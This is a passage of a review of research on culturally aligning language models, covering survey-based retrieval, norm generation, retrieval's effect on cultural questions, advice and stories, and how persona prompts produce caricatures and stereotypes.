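3. A second model, called a reranker, reads the new person's description together with each candidate's and scores how well they match. This is slower than comparing vectors but can pick up more detail.
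4. The three best candidates' summaries go into the prompt, along with the new person's demographics and the question.
5. The prompt tells the model to find the closest match among the three, infer from that person's values how the new person would respond, and choose an option.

The system doesn't use the question in its search, so it retrieves the same three people whether it has to predict a view on taxes or on divorce. The model receives only a one-paragraph summary of each person's 207 answers. In one of the paper's examples, the system has to predict what a 63-year-old American Protestant thinks of premarital sex. The retrieved summaries, as printed, mention family, tolerance, civil rights and financial responsibility but not sex, so the model still has to guess.

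Seo and colleagues tested the system on six other surveys, using GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small models from 2024. They recorded only which half of the scale each answer fell in, and counted how often each model chose the correct half. The table gives the percentages for GPT-4o mini. "Demographics only" is a persona prompt built from the same demographic paragraph.

| Survey | No information | Demographics only | ValuesRAG |
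|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 55.7 | 57.4 | 60.2 |
| United States | 60.3 | 75.6 | 77.8 |
| China | 40.2 | 48.1 | 53.9 |
| India | 61.1 | 61.6 | 70.0 |
| Latin America | 42.0 | 47.4 | 50.3 |
| Africa | 39.2 | 55.6 | 59.5 |
| Average | 49.7 | 57.6 | 62.0 |

Adding retrieval to the persona prompt raised scores by 4.3 percentage points on average, with the largest gain in India. For Gemini, the average gain was 3.2 points, and the persona alone did slightly better than the persona with retrieval in Latin America. GPT-4o mini reached only 51.2% when given five worked examples from the test survey and no demographics.

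These gains are consistent but start from a low base. Tossing a coin would put half the answers in the correct half of the scale, so the Latin American result is no better than chance. The scoring is also crude. On a scale from 1 to 10, it treats answers of 5 and 6 as opposites and answers of 1 and 5 as the same.

Most of the benefit came from the first person retrieved. GPT-4o mini scored 60.8% with one summary, 62.0% with three, 61.7% with five and 60.7% with ten. Seo and colleagues attribute the decline to less relevant summaries diluting the useful ones. They chose three using these same test surveys, which slightly inflates the headline figure, but the model scored higher with every number of summaries they tried than with the persona prompt.

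Another test shows how much a summary leaves out. The researchers held back 52 of the WVS value questions and asked the models to predict a respondent's answers to them from a one-paragraph summary of 207 of that person's other answers. This should be close to a best case, since the summary was the respondent's own and no retrieval was involved. GPT-4o mini scored 68.9%, barely better than the 67.5% it scored with only demographics such as age, country and religion.

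The experiments don't show that the improvement comes from demographic matching. An obvious control would be to retrieve three random respondents from the same country. If they worked almost as well, the system would mostly be supplying national information, which doesn't require demographic matching. The search also doesn't require matches to come from the right country. The matches in the paper's American and Chinese examples do, but the African survey covers 34 countries, and if the WVS wave left out someone's country, their closest match has to come from another one.

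### Norms from five survey questions

Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025), in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, turn survey results into general statements about a country. Their method is called CNCA, for Cultural Norm-based Cultural Alignment. They took 261 WVS questions on 13 topics and set aside five questions per topic as material for norms, leaving the rest for testing. They did this for 18 countries and tried three ways of getting a model to write the norms:

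- from the topic and country alone, with no survey data;
- from the five questions and the most common answer to each;
- from the five questions and all the answer options, ranked from most to least common.

With survey data, the model first writes one norm per question and then combines them into a broader one. For religion in the United States, it first wrote, for example, that a majority of Americans believe in life after death and that a significant portion believe in hell. The combined norm is that Americans "hold and express core religious beliefs" about God, heaven and hell. It leaves out the words "majority" and "significant portion", along with an earlier reference to the country's pluralism.

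At this stage, the system looks up norms by the test question's topic and country, without a search, and places both the individual norms and the combined norm in the prompt. The comparison prompt already includes the persona "You are a real person with a/an [country] cultural background", so any improvement shows what the norms add to a persona, which many studies of retrieval leave unclear.

The score compares the model's answers *r* with the most common human answers *a*:

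score = 100 × (1 − √Σ(*a*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ)² / largest possible distance)

Suppose there are three questions with four options each. If the most common answers are 1, 1 and 2, and the model answers 1, 2 and 4, the distance is √(0 + 1 + 4) = 2.24. The largest possible distance, allowing three steps per question, is √27 = 5.20, so the score is 100 × (1 − 2.24 / 5.20) = 57.

Wang and colleagues tested three small open models that imitate the step-by-step reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and averaged the scores over the 18 countries and three runs.

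| Method | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country persona only | 61.22 | 64.13 | 65.55 |
| Plus norms from the topic alone | 61.19 | 64.77 | 66.40 |
| Plus norms from the most common answers | 61.66 | 65.80 | 68.24 |
| Plus norms from ranked answers | 61.11 | 64.12 | 65.94 |
| Plus worked examples | 60.38 | 62.05 | 67.21 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 61.87 | 64.91 | 65.99 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning and answers | 62.48 | 61.28 | 66.20 |

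Norms based on the most common answers improved the scores of all three models, by 2.69 points for the 14B model, 1.67 for the 8B model and only 0.44 for the 7B model. If we treat the distance from a perfect score as the cultural gap, the norms closed about 8% of the gap that remained after the persona prompt for the 14B model and 1% for the 7B model. On a four-option scale, the 14B model's typical error would fall from about 1.03 steps to 0.95. The improvement is statistically significant, but a user would struggle to notice it.

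Norms written from the topic alone, without any survey data, added 0.85 points, about a third of the 14B model's gain. This part must come from what the model had already learned.

Ranked answers contain more information than the most common answer alone, yet they helped less. Wang and colleagues think the extra detail acted as noise, and both Qwen models did better when they received three of these norms instead of five. The scoring may also be partly responsible. It rewards only the most common answer, so knowing what the minority thinks can't improve the score. A ranking without percentages also doesn't show whether the split was 51–49 or 90–10.

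Norms raised the scores of all three models, while worked examples (survey questions and their answers placed in the prompt) added 1.66 points for the 14B model but lowered the scores of the two smaller ones. Rewriting survey results as general statements therefore seems to make them easier to apply to a new question. Fine-tuning on the 65 questions set aside for each country beat the norms only for the 7B model. When the 14B model was fine-tuned on reasoning that used the norms, its best score was 66.90, below the 68.24 it reached with the norms in its prompt.

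They conclude that models with stronger reasoning make better use of norms, but the evidence for this is limited. Larger models did gain more, but size changes many things besides reasoning. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which is the same size as the reasoning model but does not reason at length, went from 66.56 to 68.86 with the same norms. Its gain of 2.30 points is slightly smaller than the reasoning model's, but its final score is higher.

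Norm quality also mattered. The 14B model scored 67.23 with norms written by the 7B model, about a point less than with its own, and the 7B model improved with norms from the larger models. A developer could therefore have a strong model write the norms once and reuse them with a cheaper model.

All of these gains are on questions from the same survey and topics as the norms. A model given the norm that most Americans believe in heaven and hell has a good hint about how they will answer the remaining questions on religion. Advising a guest or a couple planning a wedding would be a much harder test, because the model would first have to identify which norm applies.

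## Do retrieved norms improve a model's answers?

Retrieval improves answers to factual questions about a culture, sometimes by more than 30 percentage points, as long as the collection being searched contains the facts. It helps less when a model has to judge someone's conduct. In studies of storytelling and advice, it has either made no measurable difference or done harm.

### Factual questions

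The largest gain comes from LatamQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about Latin American culture, each based on one Wikipedia article. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 5,848 of these questions, covering subjects such as music, film and food. Without retrieved passages, the model chose the right answer out of four 60.2% of the time. Adding the five most similar passages to its prompt raised this to 93.4% and cut its errors by 83%.

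This is close to a best case for retrieval. The system searched the articles the questions came from, so the answer was always there, and it searched only those on the right subject. Poulenard and colleagues also deliberately chose a small model, because retrieval would have added little to one that had already learned the facts.

Poulenard and colleagues then converted the articles into short statements of fact, each linking two things by a relation. When they put the closest statements in the prompt, the model scored only 75.6%. With an extra component trained on questions of the same type, it reached 89.7%. They attribute the remaining shortfall to details lost in the conversion. Most norm collections also reduce longer texts to short statements, so they may lose useful details too.

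In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Processing in Large Language Models*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 10,158 questions about the Hakka, a minority in Taiwan with its own language and customs. They sorted the questions by the kind of thinking each requires, from recalling a fact to creating something new. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with retrieval for five of the six kinds.

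| Kind of question | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling | 69.3 → 92.1 | 68.8 → 93.9 | 76.6 → 96.7 |
| Understanding | 84.2 → 94.3 | 84.5 → 94.6 | 86.2 → 96.2 |
| Applying | 79.3 → 90.1 | 80.1 → 90.5 | 82.3 → 92.4 |
| Evaluating | 85.9 → 90.4 | 85.6 → 90.4 | 84.3 → 91.6 |
| Creating | 83.3 → 85.7 | 84.8 → 86.0 | 82.8 → 85.8 |

Retrieval added 20 to 25 points on recall questions but only one to three on creation questions, even though the models still got about one in seven of the creation questions wrong. An encyclopedia entry can name a Hakka festival but is unlikely to contain the best plan for a Hakka art exhibition. Every question was multiple choice, and experts had decided in advance which proposal was best, so the models didn't have to create anything. As with LatamQA, the questions came from the material the system searched.

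Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the questions and the knowledge base came from different sources. They used about 34,000 English questions from BLEnD, which covers everyday matters such as food, sport, work and family life. The questions concerned ten countries: Iran, China, South Korea, Indonesia, Britain, Spain, Greece, the United States, Mexico and Ethiopia. They built a knowledge base of about 468,000 entries by combining CultureAtlas and CultureBank with two other collections, one of landmarks, dishes and art forms and one of national stereotypes.

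Three small models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and OLMo 2 7B, answered questions with and without the knowledge base. With its best version, they averaged 80.5% correct, which was not significantly better than without retrieval (p = .09). Only Gemini could also search the web, which significantly improved its answers. On Ethiopian questions, Gemini scored 60.3% alone, 62.9% with the best version of the knowledge base and 74.2% with web search.

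The web probably worked better than the knowledge base because it covers much more. But GPT-4o mini with the knowledge base scored slightly higher overall than Gemini with the web, so the choice of model mattered too.

Newer models make fewer errors for retrieval to correct. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that used an extended version of BLEnD. The highest-ranked system for short answers searched a collection of regional knowledge and passed the results to GPT-5.2. It averaged 59.5% on the new questions, the same as GPT-4.1 with a simple instruction and no retrieval. The retrieval system did better on Spanish questions about Ecuador (69.8% against 53.2%) and Basque questions (56.4% against 46.0%), but worse on Tamil questions about Singapore (51.0% against 65.2%).

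This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the two systems used different models and the results don't include GPT-5.2 on its own. The scores are also probably too low, because an answer had to match one that native speakers had given, apart from differences such as accent marks or word endings. When one team had people check its system's Persian answers, the system scored 18 points higher than it did with automatic scoring.

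Ousidhoum and colleagues left the older BLEnD questions out of their main results. Some systems had perfect or near-perfect scores on them, and the questions were released in 2024, so recent models may have trained on them. Retrieval could look useless on these questions simply because the model has already seen the answers.

On harder tasks, web search has given modest gains to models from 2025. *CulturALL* (2026) tests models on multi-step problems set in particular cultures, and search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 37.9% to 44.5%. The Qwen models gained little, possibly because they were worse at using what they found. In *MINERVA-Cultural* (2026), which asks questions about long videos, search raised GPT-5's score from 42.2 to 44.8. The main difficulty there was recognising what was on screen, which text search can't help with.

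### Judging conduct

Questions about conduct often don't state the norm needed to answer them, so a model can fail either by not finding the norm or by misapplying it. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024), in *NormAd*, designed a test that separates these failures. They took etiquette norms for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource, and used GPT-4 Turbo to turn them into 2,633 short stories. The model being tested has to classify a character's action as acceptable, unacceptable or neither.

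In one story, Michael has dinner at a friend's house and finishes everything on his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The story doesn't say where this happens. The model receives one of three kinds of context:

- the country, which is Egypt;
- the country and a value, here respect and appreciation for the host's effort;
- the exact norm, that it is correct to leave a little food to signify abundance and show appreciation.

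By that norm, Michael's behaviour was unacceptable. The table shows how often the best models and human participants gave the expected answer.

| Context | Best models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 51–56% | Not tested |
| Country and value | 59–63% | 91.6% |
| Exact norm | 81.8% (Mistral 7B), 87.6% (GPT-4) | 95.6% |

When given only the country, the best models were wrong almost half the time. Giving them the exact norm removed most of these errors, so a perfect search would have helped a lot. But even with the norm, Mistral got 18% of the stories wrong and GPT-4 got 12% wrong. GPT-4 may have had an unfair advantage because a version of it wrote the stories. Better search can't fix these remaining errors, because the models already had the right norm and failed to apply it.

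Adding the value helped much less. A model given the value that a guest should appreciate the host's effort can still answer that an empty plate is the best way to show appreciation.

The models did worst on stories where the right answer was "neither". In one of these, Alex is having lunch at a friend's house and offers some of the meal to an unexpected visitor. The norm supplied with the story is that it's fine to compliment the food whether or not you like it, which has nothing to do with sharing it. Even when given the norm, the five better models averaged 42% on such stories, while people scored 98%. A poor search creates the same problem when it adds a norm that doesn't apply to the prompt.

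The human figures come from small samples. Two graduate students judged 480 stories with the exact norm. For the version with a country and a value, graduate students from India, China and South Korea judged only 12 stories each about their own country. They knew those cultures well, while the models were tested on all 75 countries.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used NormAd to test models that had to rely on whatever norms a search found. Web search improved Gemini's judgments whether the prompt stated only the country or also the value. Given only the country, GPT-4o mini and OLMo did best with the knowledge base, provided that they first checked each entry for relevance. When the prompt also stated the value, GPT-4o mini did best without retrieval, and the knowledge base made no significant difference to OLMo. The value may already have supplied part of what the retrieved entries offered,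 in which case the entries mostly added irrelevant material.

Newer models also have trouble applying the norms they have learned. *CultureForest* (2026) contains 5,378 questions about 53 countries and regions, each based on three norms from the Cultural Atlas. All the leading models tested scored above 90% when choosing the best of four actions. They did far worse when they had to judge each action separately and got credit only if all four judgments were correct. GPT-5.2 scored 53%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 51%.

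The all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates this drop. If a model judges each action correctly 85% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all four right only about 52% of the time (0.85⁴). But an assistant that misjudges about one action in seven would still often give bad advice.

Putting the three exact norms in the prompt improved the models' scores in *CultureForest*. The leading models gained similar amounts, and their ranking stayed the same. A separate check of which norms each model already knew also suggests that knowing the norms is only part of the problem. GPT-5.2 recognised the fewest norms of the leading models yet judged the actions most accurately.

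When the models wrote their own answers, they broke a norm less than 1% of the time. But in roughly a quarter to a third of cases, answers from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro neither followed the relevant norm nor broke it. These answers are safer than ones that break a norm, but they are little help to someone who wants to know what to do.

### Guessing nationality from a stereotype

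More information can also make an answer worse. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues gave the models about 4,600 questions that describe a person with one word, such as "fighter", and list four nationalities. One nationality matches a stereotype, but an answer counts as correct only if the model says it is unsure.

Gemini did best without retrieval. It chose the stereotyped nationality considerably more often when it used web search. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that web text can present stereotypes as facts and make the model more likely to agree with them. The search may also have made the model less likely to answer that it was unsure, because the results seemed to answer the question.

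The knowledge base included 6,871 stereotypes, in sentences such as "One stereotype of Japanese is conventional." Yet when the results for the three models were combined, the models avoided stereotyped answers significantly more often with the best version of the knowledge base than with no retrieval. This may be because the entries are labeled as stereotypes, which web pages repeating the same claims usually are not, so the models are less likely to treat them as facts.

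### Writing stories

The tests so far have fixed answers. To see whether retrieval also improves open-ended writing, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues turned five BLEnD questions and five NormAd stories into requests for a story. The requests included a story about people eating fruit and one in which someone arrives at a dinner party at a socially acceptable time. They adapted each request to the ten countries and had Gemini write stories without retrieval, with the knowledge base and with web search.

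Nine people from each country rated how culturally informed the stories about their country were, from 0 to 4. They didn't know which method had produced each story. Each person rated 30 stories, for a total of 2,700 ratings.

The choice among the three methods made no significant difference (p = .827), and there was no sign that retrieval helped for some countries and not others (p = .651). The experiment was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected a fairly modest effect, but it could have missed a very small one.

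Web search may have helped more than its scores reflect, because Gemini sometimes responded to the search results by summarising the topic instead of telling a story, and the raters gave these summaries low scores. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also point to stories about a meal in Mexico, where retrieval from the knowledge base added *carne asada* and a guessing game, and web search added *enchiladas verdes* and *pozole*.

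But the story written without retrieval already had *mole poblano*, tequila and traditional songs. Retrieval changed the food far more than the plot, since in all three versions a grandmother heads a big, laughing family while the older relatives tell stories.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues conclude that cultural awareness involves two abilities. One is propositional knowledge, or knowing facts about a culture, such as its most popular fruit. The other is cultural fluency, the ability to write and speak like someone who has lived in the culture. Someone can learn from a book that Iranian guests decline food before accepting it and still not know how often to decline, or how to do it without sounding rehearsed.

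This distinction fits the results, but one experiment with a small 2024 model is not enough to show that retrieval can't improve fluency. The knowledge base consisted mostly of short statements and encyclopedia summaries, which contain few examples of how people talk to one another. Retrieved dialogue or fiction from the country might help more. The stories were also all in English, so a Mexican rater had to judge a story about a Mexican family dinner with no Spanish dialogue.

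*AdaCultureSafe* (2026) reports a similar gap between what models know about local customs and how respectfully they answer questions about those customs. The models knew more about some countries' customs than others, but they did not answer more respectfully about the countries they knew better.

### Giving advice

Zhang and colleagues tested models' advice while developing NORMCRAFT, the system that writes norms for a second model to use. Their main responder, the model that gives the advice, was Qwen3.5-4B. They gave it 483 questions from the SafeWorld benchmark, each with a cultural setting, and 1,885 requests for advice based on CultureBank entries. Each request came with reference norms that a good answer should reflect.

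A judge model extracted every claim about norms from an answer and checked which ones matched the reference. This produces two scores:

coverage = share of answers with at least one matching claim

faithfulness = average of (matching claims / all claims about norms) across the answers

Suppose the reference for the dinner in Tehran says only that a guest first declines more food, and an answer tells the traveller to bring sweets, wait for the host to sit down, avoid politics and decline the first offer. The answer counts as covered because one of its four claims matches the reference, but its faithfulness is only 25%. An answer that only advised declining the first offer would also count as covered, and its faithfulness would be 100%.

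Answers that mention many things tend to score higher on coverage. Precise answers tend to score higher on faithfulness, but good advice that is missing from the reference lowers the faithfulness score.

| Norms supplied to Qwen3.5-4B | SafeWorld coverage | SafeWorld faithfulness | CultureBank coverage | CultureBank faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 31.7% | 81.3% | 17.2% |
| Retrieved by keyword | 50.9% | 30.8% | 45.3% | 13.5% |
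| Retrieved by vector | 49.1% | 27.8% | 50.1% | 15.4% |
| Written by an untrained generator | 72.7% | 43.4% | 67.7% | 18.6% |
| Untrained generator with three examples | 74.1% | 49.3% | 74.9% | 23.7% |
| Written by NORMCRAFT | 76.8% | 53.2% | 81.6% | 28.1% |

Retrieval lowered all four scores. The drop was small on SafeWorld, but coverage on CultureBank fell by more than 30 points. The responder seems to have based its advice on the retrieved norms even when they didn't fit the question, and left out relevant points it would otherwise have made.

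The collection's small size probably explains much of this. It held 2,016 statements derived from NORMCRAFT's training examples, or about 16 for each of the 124 countries and regions covered. The search returned the three closest matches, but a collection this small will often have nothing suitable. Zhang and colleagues included retrieval to check whether access to the training norms could explain NORMCRAFT's success, not to build the best possible search. The result is therefore good evidence that irrelevant norms distract a small model, but weak evidence against searching a large collection or the web.

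Norms written for the particular question worked much better on SafeWorld. The generator was Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model than the responder. Without special training, it raised coverage by 20 points, and NORMCRAFT's training added another four. On CultureBank, the untrained generator lowered coverage, and training only restored it to its original level, although faithfulness improved a lot. Part of the untrained generator's poor result may come from the scoring. When it failed to produce usable norms, Zhang and colleagues scored the CultureBank answer as zero, but on SafeWorld they let the responder answer without norms.

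A strong general model can also write the norms. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the generator, SafeWorld coverage was 84.3%, compared with 76.8% for NORMCRAFT, but faithfulness was slightly lower, at 49.4%. Retrieved statements also did little to help the untrained generator, lowering both of its SafeWorld scores and slightly raising both of its CultureBank scores.

All the scores in the table come from one judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Two people checked its scoring by rating answers to 50 SafeWorld questions without knowing which system had written them. They confirmed that NORMCRAFT beat the responder alone, with coverage of 73% against 51%. The untrained generator with three examples did slightly better than NORMCRAFT, with 75% coverage and a faithfulness of 47.6% against 45.8%, but the differences between these two systems are well within the margin of error, so the human ratings don't show that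 either is better. The two raters didn't score the retrieval systems, so the finding that retrieval did harm depends only on the judge model.

The responder models in this study had at most 27 billion parameters, and the smallest generally gained the most from NORMCRAFT's norms. A leading commercial assistant would probably gain less, because it can already infer many of the same norms itself.

### When retrieval helps and when it distracts

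Retrieval can correct wrong answers, but it can also spoil right ones. Suppose a model answers a share *a* of questions correctly on its own. If retrieved text corrects a share *r* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of its right ones, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *s*

Suppose retrieving local norms corrects 40% of a model's wrong answers and makes 5% of its right ones wrong. If the model starts at 60% accuracy for one country, its accuracy rises by 13 points (0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.13). If it starts at 95% for another, its accuracy falls by about three points (0.05 × 0.4 − 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ −0.03). At these rates, retrieval stops helping once the model is right about 89% of the time without retrieval.

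This may be why the same system can help with one country and harm another. In the competition that Ousidhoum and colleagues describe, a team called CultRAG found that retrieval improved answers about Japan and Ethiopia but sometimes worsened answers about the United Kingdom and the United States. The team suggested searching only when the model's confidence in its answer is low. This should work if confidence is lower when the answer is wrong, but the system would not search when the model gives a mistaken stereotype with high confidence.

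The formula also helps explain why the studies disagree. In LatamQA, the model had little relevant knowledge and made many errors, but the collection always contained the answer, so retrieval corrected most of them. In the NORMCRAFT experiment, the collection rarely contained the right norm, so retrieval could correct few errors and could often distract the model.

Developers can reduce the harm by checking that retrieved text is relevant before giving it to the model. In the combined results for the three models that Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested, retrieval with this check beat retrieval without it on both BLEnD and NormAd. GPT-4o mini, however, did best on BLEnD without the check.

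A better collection of norms would also help, but making it bigger isn't enough for advice. A factual question often needs only one retrieved sentence, whereas the traveller in Tehran needs to know whether the custom applies to foreigners, whether it is different among close friends, and what to do if the host doesn't ask again. If the retrieved entry leaves out these details, the model has to guess them from its training.

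## When does a cultural prompt produce a caricature?

A cultural prompt produces a caricature when the answer becomes more about the named group than about the question. Suppose somebody tells a model to answer as a person from Iran and asks how to choose a laptop. Here are two invented answers:

- "I check the price on the day I buy, because it moves with the dollar, and I ask who will honour the guarantee."
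- "I discuss it with the whole family around the samovar, then I bargain in the bazaar, as my grandfather did for carpets."

Both are recognisably Iranian. The first contains legitimate local detail, because the exchange rate affects the price of an imported laptop. The second collects things outsiders associate with Iran and is almost no help with laptops.

A stereotype is a generalisation about a social group, such as the belief that Iranians bargain over everything. Caricatures often contain stereotypes, but either can occur alone. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) had GPT-4 write forum comments as various kinds of people. When asked to write as a woman, with no set topic, it praised a new vacuum cleaner. This is a stereotype, but the comments it wrote as a woman scored low for caricature. When asked to write as a nonbinary person about computers and electronics, it wrote about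 identity and activism instead. Such a comment can be friendly and even true, but it leaves out the opinions nonbinary people have about computers.

### How CoMPosT measures caricature

The name comes from context, model, persona and topic, and the test depends mainly on the last two. For a Hispanic person's comment on health, it works like this:

1. GPT-4 writes 100 such comments. It also writes 100 comments on health by "a person" and 100 by a Hispanic person with no topic.
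2. Software turns every comment into a vector. A classifier learns to tell the Hispanic persona's comments on health from those by "a person", using 80% of them, and then sorts the other 20%. If it does no better than chance, the persona has made no detectable difference and there is no caricature to measure.
3. The software finds the words that distinguish the persona-only comments from the topic-only comments. The sentences containing these words define two poles, one for the persona and one for the topic.
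4. It measures how far the comments being tested lean toward the persona pole, on a scale where the topic-only comments score 0 and the persona-only comments score 1.

exaggeration = (tested − topic only) / (persona only − topic only)

If the similarity to the persona pole's direction is −0.2 for the topic-only comments, 0.3 for the persona-only comments and 0.1 for the tested comments, the exaggeration is (0.1 − (−0.2)) / (0.3 − (−0.2)) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The tested comments, which are about health, are then closer to what the model writes about being Hispanic than to what it writes about health.

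Cheng, Piccardi and Yang tested 15 personas in two simulated settings, an online forum and an interview. A classifier could distinguish every persona from the default, with over 95% accuracy in the interviews. In the forum, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas were the most exaggerated. The top five were the same in the interviews, except that an 80-year-old persona replaced the Black persona. Men and women had some of the lowest exaggeration scores. More surprisingly, so did Asian personas.

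The topics that produced the most exaggeration were broad and uncontroversial, led by health, philosophy and religion, education, relationships, and finance. Exaggeration fell when the researchers made the health topic more specific in five stages. A plausible reason is that a one-word topic gives the model little to discuss except the persona, whereas a question about overcoming a fear of driving gives it a specific problem to address.

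These results cover a 2023 model and, apart from the broad "Middle Eastern" label, only American social groups, so they don't show which countries are caricatured most. The method also compares GPT-4's output only with other GPT-4 output. Real Hispanic forum users might mention their background more often than the default "person" does, and without their comments for comparison, the score can't show when GPT-4 mentions it too often.

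### Flattering words and a shared plot

For *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) collected 2,700 descriptions by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They looked for words significantly more common for one group than for the group that American writing treats as the default, which for ethnicity is white people. "Headscarf", "religious" and "traditional" distinguished the descriptions of Middle Eastern people, while "culture", "proud" and "heritage" recurred for several groups.

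None of the distinguishing words was negative, according to a standard sentiment tool. A filter for insults would therefore have passed all of these descriptions, although they reduce people to their ancestry. This is partly a result of the prompt, since the only details it gives about the person to be described are a gender and an ethnicity.

Stories also have a plot, so the group's label doesn't have to supply all the content. Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, asked five models for children's stories on 125 topics, each written for a child of one of 193 nationalities. A classifier identified the nationality almost perfectly from GPT-4o mini's stories. After the researchers hid the 11% of words most strongly tied to particular nationalities, its accuracy fell to roughly chance. For the other four models, the share of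 words that had to be hidden was between 9% and 17%.

Many of the hidden words filled the same slots in different stories. Stories for 58 nationalities had a child who "loved to play" something, which was baseball for Americans, cricket for Indians and hockey for Canadians. Many stories also had a school with a local name, such as a Korean school named after the *hanbok*, a traditional dress.

Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the models put local words into a shared template. With those words hidden, GPT-4o mini's stories for different nationalities were 83% as similar to one another as its stories for the same nationality. But the template is loose, because even with the local words hidden, two stories on the same topic shared only about 2% of their four-word sequences. The method also compares only wording, so it can miss differences in what the characters value.

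Among local words that match a list of known stereotypes, those for 19 countries, mostly in Africa and West Asia, were offensive on average, according to human ratings. These matches made up less than 2% of GPT-4o mini's local words even for Australia, the country with the most matches.

Caricatures also appear in other tasks. In *From Anger to Joy* (2025), four models played people of 110 nationalities and predicted the emotion a situation would cause. One model predicted anger when playing an American and sadness when playing a Zambian, and the differences between nationalities overgeneralised real cultural norms. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) studied three image generators that rewrite a user's request before drawing it. It found that the rewriting added snow, pine and birch to requests about Finland, even when they concerned politics or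 advertising.

### Naming a country and using its language

GPT-4o answers "orange" when someone asks it in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but when they ask about pumpkins in Japan, it answers "green", the colour of most Japanese pumpkins. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, call this difference the explicit–implicit localization gap. The model has the local knowledge but often doesn't use it until the prompt names the place.

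They measured the gap with nearly 12,000 questions about names, cities, food, customs and laws. Each question offered an American answer and one from Turkey, Russia, France or Bangladesh, and the model had to choose between them. One version was in the local language and named no country. The other was in English and began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", which makes it a user-country prompt rather than a persona prompt.

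localization gap = share of local answers with the country named − share with the local language alone

The gap was above 10 percentage points for most of the seven models. It was 35 points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for Gemma 2 27B, and 37 for the small Llama 3.1 model and 20 for the large one. The largest gap was 68 points, for Aya 8B in Bengali. Because the two versions also differ in language, part of that gap may come from the model's weaker Bengali.

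The gap is not always a fault. Two of the questions ask which of two names is probably the user's and which of two cities they probably live in. With no country in the prompt, GPT-4o refused to answer 32% of the name questions and 64% of the city questions. That seems reasonable, since someone who writes in French may live in Dakar. Adding one local word, such as "baklava" or "lira", removed most of the gap, so a full sentence about the user isn't necessary.

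### What naming the country does to open-ended writing

Veselovsky and colleagues also gave the models 24 open-ended requests, such as to write a story about a boy and his kite, give a local recipe, invent a new holiday or explain photosynthesis. Each model answered every request 30 times in each language, with and without the country named. The researchers then turned the answers into vectors and measured their average cosine similarity, which is higher when the answers are more alike.

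| Model | Language alone | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.337 | 0.368 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.333 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.301 | 0.332 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.298 | 0.323 |
| GPT-4o | 0.317 | 0.324 |

Naming the country made the answers of the four open models more alike. GPT-4o's answers also became more alike, but the increase was small enough to be chance. Stronger models may lose less variety, but one model is weak evidence for that.

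Users would also want some of the increase in similarity. Thirty recipes for a local dish should become more alike once the prompt specifies which country "local" refers to, but explanations of photosynthesis have no similar reason to. The published averages combine all 24 requests, so they don't show how much of the lost variety was a real loss. Comparing the model's stories with 30 by Turkish writers would also help measure that.

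GPT-4o compared pairs of answers and picked the one that relied more on clichés about the culture, or called a tie. It picked answers to prompts that named the country far more often than answers to prompts that used only the language. For Gemma 2 9B in Turkish, the stereotyping score was 0.222 with the country named and 0.003 with the language alone (higher means more stereotyped).

But GPT-4o also rated the answers that named the country as more faithful to the culture. For Turkey, they scored 0.267, against 0.083 for the others. An answer with no trace of Turkey can neither stereotype Turks nor represent them well. The judge was a language model, and Veselovsky and colleagues recommend a study with people from these cultures.

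### Steering without the country's name

Activation steering can make an answer more local without any country in the prompt. Veselovsky and colleagues did it with Gemma 2 9B in three steps:

1. They ran the model on questions with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", and recorded its internal state at one layer, just before it answered.
2. They subtracted the average state without the sentence from the average state with it. The result is a steering vector *v*.
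3. For a new request, they added a multiple of *v* to the model's state at that layer while it generated each token.

new state = old state + α*v*

The experiments on open-ended requests used layer 25 and α = 2. The method doesn't change the model's parameters, but it requires access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial assistant don't have.

The table compares the three approaches for Gemma 2 9B. The English row uses the United States as the country.

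| Language | Similarity, language alone | Similarity, country named | Similarity, steered | Stereotype score, country named | Stereotype score, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.367 | 0.400 | 0.359 | 0.125 | 0.114 |
| Russian | 0.265 | 0.312 | 0.283 | 0.158 | 0.089 |
| French | 0.341 | 0.374 | 0.352 | 0.192 | 0.267 |
| Turkish | 0.396 | 0.434 | 0.411 | 0.222 | 0.103 |
| English | 0.285 | 0.339 | 0.286 | 0.403 | 0.156 |

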